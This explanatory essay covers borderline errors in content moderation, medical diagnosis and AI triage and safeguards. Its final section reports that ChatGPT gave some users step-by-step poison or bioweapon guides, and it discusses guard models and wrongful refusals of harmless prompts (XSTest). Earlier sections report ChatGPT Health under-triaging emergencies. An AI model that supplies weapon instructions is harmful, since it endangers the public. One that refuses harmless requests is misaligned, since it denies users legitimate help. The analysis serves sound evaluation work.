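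*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) is the first decision on an account ban by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. The Board upheld the ban because the account had twice posted a journalist's picture with a bullseye over her face, but it strongly criticised how long Meta took to act. Meta had promptly removed an anti-gay slur and a sexual image from the same account. The two bullseye pictures were severe violations, which the Board calls clear and credible threats, yet they stayed up until after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. Meta's first review then led only to the removal of a post calling her a "whore", and only a second review identified the threats.

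The Board also received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who said they didn't understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had never posted anything like it. The Board recommends that platforms prioritise human review of appeals in "edge cases". That might not help these users. If their accounts are right, their cases weren't borderline, and a system that misclassified them with high confidence wouldn't mark them as edge cases.

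The Board also criticizes Instagram for having almost no penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Instagram can stop an account from broadcasting live, which many users never do, but it doesn't suspend accounts temporarily. A reviewer who is unsure whether an account is dangerous must therefore risk either leaving a dangerous account active or permanently banning a harmless one, and either mistake could do serious harm. A temporary suspension would reduce the harm from both, much as a warning label can for a doubtful post.

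### Disputes between Reddit moderators

Some subreddits (Reddit communities) publish logs of everything their moderators do, so researchers can study disputed decisions directly. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed five years of logs from 24 subreddits, covering 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve a post or comment. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on it. A moderator could be a person or a bot, and bots took 44% of all actions.

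Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but the share of cases must be lower because each disputed case involves at least two actions. The 578,251 actions in disputed cases can belong to at most about 289,000 cases, or 8% of the 3.7 million items in the logs.

Most of the disputes were between a bot and a person. In 87% of disputed cases, a bot acted first and a human acted last, and in 93% of those, a human approved the item directly after the bot had removed it. (Alipour and colleagues also write that only 46% of disputed cases involved a bot, which is impossible if bots acted first in 87% of them. The 46% may be the bots' share of the actions in these cases, since a removal by a bot and an approval by a human count as one action each.)

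Many of the bots were simple keyword filters. One removed a comment by a self-described "europoor" because the word was on a list of racist terms. Another enforced a ban on transgender topics and removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". These removals counted as disputes because someone reversed them, but moderators probably wouldn't disagree about them.

A human acted both first and last in only 8% of disputed cases. This figure understates disagreement among people, because they can also disagree after a bot has acted. In one example, a bot removed a comment, one moderator restored it and another removed it again. The logs also can't show how many cases would have divided the moderators, because a disagreement can appear only if more than one person looked at the case.

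Going by the moderators' stated reasons, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones, probably because it depends on what the writer intended. Formatting rules, which rarely need interpretation, made up about 11% of undisputed cases. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues take this as evidence that experts correct less experienced colleagues, but it could also mean that senior moderators have the final say.

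Alipour and colleagues tested how well six language models handle such cases. They drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of removals and approvals in each half. They gave the models each comment along with the subreddit's description and rules, and compared the models' decisions with the moderators' final ones. Meta's Llama 70B performed best.

| Kind of case | Macro-F1 of Llama 70B |
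|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.51 |

Random guessing would score about 0.50, so the model was barely better than chance on cases where humans disagreed. It wasn't good at the undisputed cases either. None of the six models is among the strongest available today, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores.

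Llama 70B did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on cases that humans had decided without dispute. Alipour and colleagues also found that a comment's text helped a trained model predict the final decision more in disputes with bots than in undisputed human cases, and least when humans had disagreed with each other. Part of the result for bots could be an artefact, because a trained model can learn that humans usually restore comments containing keywords that trigger a filter. But Llama 70B, whose only context was the subreddit's description and rules, also did well on these cases. A disputed case is therefore not necessarily ambiguous, since often one party to the dispute was a bad filter.

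Undisputed cases aren't necessarily clear. In those involving bots, the text was a poor guide to the outcome, perhaps because bots also remove comments for reasons the text doesn't show, such as a new account. Other cases may be undisputed only because nobody checked the bot's decision. Testing a classifier on the disputed cases would mostly show whether it beats a keyword filter. The disputes among humans are the relevant ones for testing it on borderline posts.

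The results may not apply to Reddit as a whole, because the subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and most were political or controversial. The data also end in November 2022, before moderators could use ChatGPT.

### Why posts near the line matter more than their number

In a November 2018 note on content governance, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook draws the line, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like the content. He proposed showing such posts to fewer people.

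If he is right, counting missed posts understates the harm from errors near the line. Classifiers A and B in the earlier example each miss 510 violating posts a day, but nearly all of A's misses are borderline. If a borderline violation gets three times as many views as a clear one, A's misses get two thirds more views in total than B's.

Later evidence supports Zuckerberg's claim only indirectly. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that feeds optimised for engagement amplify divisive content, but a divisive post can be far from breaking any rule. In the paper's own Twitter data, violent hate speech didn't attract significantly more early engagement than comparable tweets, but the violent tweets were already over the line, not just close to it. Neither finding shows how engagement changes as posts approach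 the line.

Posts that fall just within the rules can also be unusually valuable. A journalist who reports a threat may have to repeat it, and people who object to an insult often quote it, so their posts contain the same words as the violation. Removing such a post can silence the target's reply while the original insult stays online. The Oversight Board has also ruled that some threats in political speech are figurative and should stay up. To recognise these cases, a moderator has to know whether the speaker was making a threat or insult, quoting one, or speaking figuratively. A filter that only matches words will get them wrong.

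### Commercial moderation services

Many smaller sites buy their moderation from large technology companies. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five such services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective. They ran the tests in 2024, so the services may have changed since. The table shows the results for two of the services on two of the datasets. ToxiGen consists of short, partly machine-generated texts that often express hatred without slurs, while Civil Comments contains longer comments with more explicit abuse.

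| Dataset | Service | Accuracy | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Google | 62.7% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| ToxiGen | Perspective | 61.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Civil Comments | Google | 69.9% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Civil Comments | Perspective | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

Perspective and Google have almost the same accuracy on ToxiGen, but Perspective flagged hardly any harmless texts and missed three quarters of the hateful ones, while Google made both kinds of error about equally often. Half of the texts in each dataset were hateful, but on a platform where only a few posts in a thousand are hateful, a service that flagged 39% of harmless posts would be unusable.

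Their errors also differ in how easily a customer could fix them. Perspective had a ROC AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the hateful texts it missed. Google's ROC AUC was only 0.65, so changing the threshold would mostly have exchanged missed hateful texts for wrongly flagged benign ones, or the reverse.

For the overall results on these two datasets, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts whose annotators had all given the same label, so Perspective missed three quarters of the texts that every annotator considered hateful. One ToxiGen example claims that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It contains no slur and names no group, but a reader would have little doubt what it means.

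The services also relied heavily on words for particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although 200 of the texts were harmless, so at least 185 of its flags were wrong. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services also tended to flag counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. A site that relied on them could silence members of a group talking about themselves while letting through attacks on the group that avoid the obvious words.

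### Hate speech that stayed online

Tonneau and colleagues measured what happened to hateful posts on Twitter, because tests of a filter don't show what a platform does with the filter's results. They collected the 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, shortly before the company changed hands, and drew a sample of 540,000 that covered eight major languages. Three trained native speakers judged whether each tweet broke Twitter's own policy on hate. On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were both hateful and violent. That is about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, 11,000 of them violent.

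Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Twitter probably didn't remove all of those for being hateful, since other tweets had disappeared almost as often and users sometimes delete their own. After adjusting for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on the method.

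Twitter's misses also didn't seem to be concentrated in borderline cases. Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that tweets the annotators confidently judged hateful disappeared more often than doubtful ones. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and some tweets that openly called for mass violence stayed online. Hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Tonneau and colleagues caution that hateful tweets are rare, so their tests for severity and annotator agreement would have detected only large differences.

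This is unlike the results of classifier tests such as those on MuDAS, where the better models made more errors on contested comments. A platform misses some violations because its classifier can't recognise them, and others because nobody looked for them or had time to review them. Violations missed for lack of searching or review can be as obvious as any that the platform catches.

Tonneau and colleagues then examined whether better automation could have solved the problem. They tried several classifiers, including Perspective, and none combined high precision with high recall at any threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. The best classifiers were much better at ranking tweets, with about half of the hateful ones among the 3.2% with the highest scores. But because hate speech is rare, a platform that removed that 3.2% would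 take down roughly 20 harmless tweets for every hateful one.

Many of the false positives used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% by score. HateXplain's annotators often disagreed about whether such posts were hateful or merely offensive. Other false positives quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated human reviewers checking the tweets that ranked highest on a combination of hate score and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the reviewers prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". Preventing 80% of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual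 revenue. They conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms allocate their resources rather than technical limits.

Their own results suggest that both matter. Arabic needed at least ten times as many moderators as German to achieve a similar reduction, partly because the classifiers' performance varied between languages and was particularly poor in non-European ones. This makes the Meta employees' complaint about languages other than English plausible, although results from Twitter in 2022 don't show how Meta's current systems perform.

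### What appeals can show

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision before an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026 and includes complaints about posts that platforms left up as well as those they removed. Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that year. It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them.

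The 70% figure covers only appealed decisions, not all decisions about reported hate speech. A case reaches the Centre only if someone notices the decision, disagrees with it, knows about the right to appeal and takes the trouble to use it. People are probably more likely to appeal when the platform is clearly wrong, and the effect can be large. Suppose a platform makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5,000 of them wrong. If people appeal 20% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones, there will be 1,000 justified appeals and 950 unjustified ones. A perfect appeals body would then overturn about 51% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of all decisions were wrong.

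The appeals body's rules also determine which cases it rules on. In its first reporting period, from November 2024 to August 2025, Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which about 3,300 were within its scope. It overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on. But according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, that share includes cases the user won by default because the platform never sent the content. The 70% figure for hate speech is more informative in this respect, because it covers cases in which the Centre reviewed the content.

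Platforms reverse a much smaller share of decisions in their own appeals. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions internally since the Act came into force, and platforms reversed 30% of them. The gap could mean either that the Centre is stricter than the platforms or that it gets the cases they handled worst. Comparisons between platforms have the same weakness. RTÉ reports that the Centre disagreed most often with TikTok's decisions to leave up reported hate speech, followed by Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, but the users of each platform may differ in which decisions they challenge.

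Appeals also reveal little about how many overturned decisions were borderline. The Centre and a platform can read the same policy differently, and if the platform defended its reading, that would help show whether the case was close. But the Centre says platforms often reject its decisions or don't respond.

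## Where do errors fall in medical screening and triage?

Doctors can often check a classifier's decision against evidence such as a biopsy or the patient's later illness, which makes errors easier to identify than when the only standard is a written policy. But a test's error rate still depends heavily on which patients the researchers tried it on.

### The same test in different patients

Medical researchers usually report a test's sensitivity together with its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. Both figures change with the mix of patients, though readers often treat them as fixed properties of the test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes this variation, which it calls the spectrum effect. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that studies can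 misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of people with and without the disease.

In an invented example, a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. It wrongly flags 2% of healthy people and 30% of people with a harmless condition that looks like the disease. Researchers first try it in a hospital on healthy volunteers and on patients, most of whom have advanced disease. A health service then uses it to screen 10,000 members of the public.

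| Group | Share the test flags | People in the hospital study | People screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 95% | 90 | 20 |
| Early disease | 60% | 10 | 80 |
| Harmless look-alike | 30% | 0 | 500 |
| Healthy | 2% | 100 | 9,400 |
| *Sensitivity* | | 91.5% | 67% |
| *Specificity* | | 98% | 96.6% |

Within each group, the test performs the same in both settings, but it looks much better in the hospital. In screening, only 17% of the people it flags have the disease, while a health service that relied on the hospital figures would expect about 32%.

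The spectrum effect is closely related to the problem of borderline cases, because many diseases lie on a continuum and a test's error rate depends on how many people are near the cut-off. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease. The test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when people's values formed a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two separate clusters.

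Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied 1,781 French women who had a cervical smear test. Of those attending routine screening, 5% had precancerous changes or cancer, compared with 62% of those who had come to a referral clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear. The test's sensitivity was 70% in the screening group and 93% in the clinic group.

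Specificity, by contrast, was higher in screening (94%) than in the clinics (60%). The disease-free women in the French clinics were a hard comparison group because their earlier smears had looked suspicious, whereas the hospital study in the invented example used healthy volunteers, who were an unrealistically easy one. Some of the difference probably came from the pathologists, who knew which women had a worrying history. When two pathologists read each smear without that knowledge and settled their disagreements, the gap in specificity shrank from 34 percentage points to 15. The sensitivity figure for screening is imprecise because only 70 of the screened women had the disease.

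### Where pathologists disagree

A biopsy settles a diagnosis only if pathologists agree on what it shows. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three experts. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) made the same comparison for moles and melanomas with 187 pathologists.

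| Tissue | Experts' diagnosis | Pathologists who gave the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | Benign, no abnormal cells | 87% |
| Breast | Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% |
| Breast | Cancer confined to the milk ducts | 84% |
| Breast | Invasive cancer | 96% |
| Skin | Harmless or slightly abnormal mole | 92% |
| Skin | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% |
| Skin | Severely abnormal mole or melanoma confined to the top layer of skin | 40% |
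| Skin | Early invasive melanoma | 43% |
| Skin | More advanced invasive melanoma | 72% |

Pathologists agreed with the experts at the two ends of each scale and often disagreed in between. In the skin study, some of them reread the same slides at least eight months later. When they had first called a mole moderately abnormal, they repeated that diagnosis only 35% of the time, compared with 83% for advanced melanoma. Much of the disagreement in the middle therefore comes from individual pathologists being inconsistent, rather than from settled differences of opinion between them.

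Both studies deliberately included a much higher share of difficult biopsies than a pathologist would normally see. Elmore and colleagues estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 83% of all such skin diagnoses in the United States, because most are of harmless moles. A classifier could match that rate overall and still be nearly useless for moderately abnormal moles. Disagreement with the reference diagnosis on one of those moles is also weak evidence of a mistake, because the reference diagnosis is the opinion of three people.

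When the experts diagnosed atypia in a breast biopsy, the pathologists gave a milder diagnosis 35% of the time and a more serious one 17% of the time. Women with atypia have a higher risk of later cancer, so a milder diagnosis can mean they miss closer monitoring, while a more serious one can lead to unnecessary surgery.

### Images that networks and dermatologists both misread

In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers and doctors struggle with the same cases. They trained five neural networks to sort magnified photographs of skin growths into eight diagnoses. All five networks got the same 823 images wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all five would have shared about three at most.

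That result alone doesn't show that the images were ambiguous, because the networks were trained on the same data and could all have learned the same errors. Cino and colleagues therefore showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of these difficult images and 80 easy ones that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists were right 66% of the time on the easy images and 30% of the time on the difficult ones. They also agreed with each other less on the difficult images, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.46 on the easy ones.

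Mistaken labels probably don't explain the drop. The researchers could trace the source of the labels for 254 difficult images, and biopsies had confirmed 245 of them. Most of these growths therefore had a definite diagnosis that the photograph didn't clearly show. The drop would have been smaller if the difficult images had been compared with ordinary ones, because the easy group contained only images that all five networks got right.

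Cino and colleagues call image quality a primary driver of the failures. But before comparing the two groups, they excluded the difficult images that the dermatologists had flagged as poor, so obviously bad photographs can't explain the measured drop. They conclude that the cause remains an open question.

The dermatologists recognised many of the melanomas that the networks missed, although the paper's title suggests that networks and experts fail together. The difficult images for which most dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis included 58 melanomas. All five networks had misclassified all 58, and the dermatologists correctly identified 31. They also wrongly diagnosed melanoma in 33 of the 94 other growths. They seem to have leaned towards the more dangerous diagnosis when in doubt, which makes sense if missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless growth.

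### A good average that hides a dangerous failure

A classifier can also fail on patients whose condition is clear to a doctor. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, which had an overall ROC AUC of 0.87. Most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

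The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. It did worst on untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, because the label "collapsed lung" covers groups of patients that differ in ways the dataset doesn't record.

A classifier can fail completely on a small group and still have a high overall score. If an aggressive cancer makes up 2% of all cancers and the classifier misses every case of it, its overall sensitivity can still be 98%. Scoring borderline and clear-cut cases separately wouldn't necessarily expose the failure, because the missed cancers could be obvious to any radiologist. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which subtypes to check, or look through the errors for a pattern.

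### Cancers that appear between screenings

Cancers that radiologists miss on a mammogram become known only later, as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports these for a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, radiologists used an AI system that also determined whether one or two of them read each mammogram.

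| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Accuracy is a poor measure for this trial because so few of the women had cancer. Screening with AI was about 98.4% accurate, but a programme that recalled nobody for further tests would have been about 99.2% accurate.

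The improvement in sensitivity is hard to interpret. The researchers assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in that group overall. Most of the additional cancers found at screening would therefore not have come to light before the next screening. Some may have been dangerous tumours that AI caught early, and others may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman, but both kinds raise sensitivity equally.

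Interval cancers are better evidence of harm prevented, because they are usually found through symptoms. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial supports the claim that AI-supported screening is not much worse than two radiologists at preventing interval cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported screening is better.

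Missing a slow-growing cancer for two years usually does less damage than missing an aggressive one. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the control group, and 38 large interval cancers, compared with 48. These differences suggest that the additional detections included some of the cancers that matter most, but the numbers are small.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

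Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested the advice of ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, within days of its launch in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with measurements such as laboratory results and one without. Each version had 16 variants, giving 960 responses in total. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark that could sway the judgement, such as a relative playing down the symptoms.

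Three doctors independently rated how urgent each case was and agreed very closely (kappa = 0.90). They assigned a single urgency level to half of the cases and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline. The table shows the results for the clear-cut cases.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
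| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The study's supplementary tables list 35% and 48% as rates of correct answers, but some summaries give them as failure rates. Pulse, a British publication for doctors, reports the 35% correctly.

ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency and worst on the least and most urgent cases, even though the doctors had agreed on the answers to those. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, in which errors are most common where experts disagree. Most of the errors on mild cases came from a lack of information. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 95% of mild cases without measurements and 34% of those with them.

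The chatbot scored 96% on the borderline cases, but that figure means little because two of the four possible answers counted as correct, and always recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours would have scored 93%. The chatbot's advice was also easier to sway in these cases. It shifted in 13% of responses to prompts with a potentially misleading remark and in 3% of responses to prompts without one, though many of the shifted answers still counted as correct. Only 21 of the 40 shifted answers recommended less urgent care, although Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes the shift as being in that direction.

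The 52% figure for emergencies comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one version of the asthma case, the patient had used an inhaler four times with only partial relief, had low oxygen and was breathing out at barely 60% of their usual best rate. The chatbot's response described this as needing prompt treatment but cited the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring.

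Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. It directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. They concluded that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. The asthma responses fit this conclusion well, but two conditions are too few to establish it.

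One of the journal's reviewers raised the same concern. With the textbook cases included, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. The reviewer also noted that the variants barely affected most of the answers, so the 960 responses aren't 960 separate tests. The 52% miss rate for emergencies comes from four descriptions of two patients.

ChatGPT Health also had a banner that directed people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with a method in mind, 24% of responses to those with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% of responses to the patient with only passive thoughts. For one patient with a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs, which didn't make the patient any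 safer. For two other patients with a method in mind, it never appeared. Nadkarni, the senior author, said that the alerts appeared to be "inverted relative to clinical risk", according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), though the full results look more erratic than inverted.

### How much depended on the format of the test?

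OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test prevented such conversations by telling the chatbot to rely only on the message and choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their descriptions were complete and well organised, so real patients' messages would probably lead to more errors.

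Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 60 descriptions, without the 16 variants, and changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy on all cases | Emergencies with insufficiently urgent advice |
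|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed across formats, but the share of emergencies missed was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. A large part of this difference came from how the researchers scored free-text answers. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scale had no level for same-day care, so the two language models that scored the answers often classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of such answers considered them safe.

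The results only partly support OpenAI's complaint. Free-text answers, which are closer to normal use, made the models look worse than letter choices did. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the reverse. Three of five models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but always recommended it in free text. The answer format affects the measured rate, but requiring a letter doesn't consistently make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

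Doctors also disagree about the asthma case, which accounted for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies. The doctor who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately, but Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the patient there. If the reviewing doctor is right, most of the emergencies ChatGPT Health was counted as missing came from a borderline case that three doctors happened to judge the same way.

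The version of the asthma case that includes measurements is still good evidence of a weakness in ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the six other models recommended the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so in 13 of 16. The format was the same, so it can't explain the difference. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and their 12 runs all used one variant of the message.

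Neither study shows whether follow-up questions would have helped. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing this with scripted answers from patients. Any benefit might be smaller in practice, because real people don't always give a chatbot the right information or follow its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean, Payne and colleagues, older models given full descriptions of medical scenarios chose the right level of care 56% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models about the same scenarios chose correctly less than 45% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot.

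### Other chatbots make different errors

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) repeated the 960 prompts with OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches the medical literature. Its advice was not urgent enough in 12.5% of emergencies, against 52% for ChatGPT Health. It was too urgent in 68% of the mildest cases, only slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 65%, so it seems to have been better at recognising these two emergencies rather than just more cautious about every case. OpenEvidence declined to answer 65 prompts, all about less urgent cases without measurements.

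In psychiatric triage, chatbots did best on emergencies and worst on cases of intermediate urgency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 112 patient descriptions written by a language model and checked by a psychiatrist. The models correctly classified 94% of emergencies, 52% of patients who needed care within 24 to 48 hours, 20% of those who needed it within a week, and 46% of routine cases. Clinicians also agreed with each other less about the two middle levels.

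Ambiguity explains only part of the low score in the middle of the urgency scale. The models still did worst on one-week cases when Weilnhammer and colleagues counted only descriptions on which at least 75% of clinicians agreed. Almost all the errors (97%) were towards more urgent care. A chatbot that exaggerates the urgency of every case will still get all the emergencies right, because there is no higher level to choose. The models ranked the patients by urgency quite similarly but set different cut-offs between levels. Adjusting each model's cut-offs improved accuracy without reducing the detection of emergencies, although Weilnhammer and colleagues checked this only on reworded messages about the same patients.

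The few emergencies that the models missed resemble ChatGPT Health's asthma errors. In all 23 cases, the model recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. It had often detected severe deterioration, but chose the less urgent recommendation because a classic warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. The models stated high confidence in all these answers, so their confidence wouldn't have helped anyone find the errors.

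*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave insufficiently urgent advice in 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only 50 responses.

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, got better results from six recent models on 50 urological cases. The models chose the right level of care in 89% of 900 responses and recognised between 93% and 100% of emergencies. Most of their errors confused patients who needed an ordinary appointment with those who could stay at home. Urologists judged 28 responses dangerous, for reasons including unsafe instructions for self-treatment. The models missed an emergency in only six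 responses, so a count of missed emergencies would omit at least 22 of the dangerous ones.

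## What do borderline errors mean for AI safeguards and other safety-critical systems?

Chatbot developers also have to decide which requests their models shouldn't answer. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, and many add a separate guard model that screens requests or answers. Either safeguard can refuse a harmless request or let a harmful one through.

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that could block health researchers. A low threshold for refusal makes sense for biological weapons, where a single miss could be catastrophic, but it would do more harm than good for questions about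 the safe dose of a painkiller.

### What one score hides about a guard model

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) ranks about 30 guard models by F1 on up to three sets of prompts. The scores depend heavily on the set. One version of the paper's own guard scored 0.89 on test prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset it was trained on, and 0.69 on another dataset, ToxicChat. The order changes too. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.12 on WildGuardMix, where a guard called LEG scored 0.87, but it beat LEG on ToxicChat by 0.61 to 0.55.

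An F1 of 0.69 also doesn't show which kind of error the guard makes. The guard could catch every harmful prompt but annoy users because 47% of its flags fall on harmless ones. It could also flag only harmful prompts but miss 47% of them, which would endanger people.

Islam and colleagues designed their guard with ambiguous prompts in mind. It compares the strongest harmless reading of a prompt with the strongest harmful one before deciding. An F1 score computed over ambiguous and obvious prompts together can't show whether this helps with the ambiguous ones.

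### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, tests directly for wrongful refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. One safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. Few people would hesitate over that question, so it isn't a borderline case by the definition used so far, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" can misclassify it as one.

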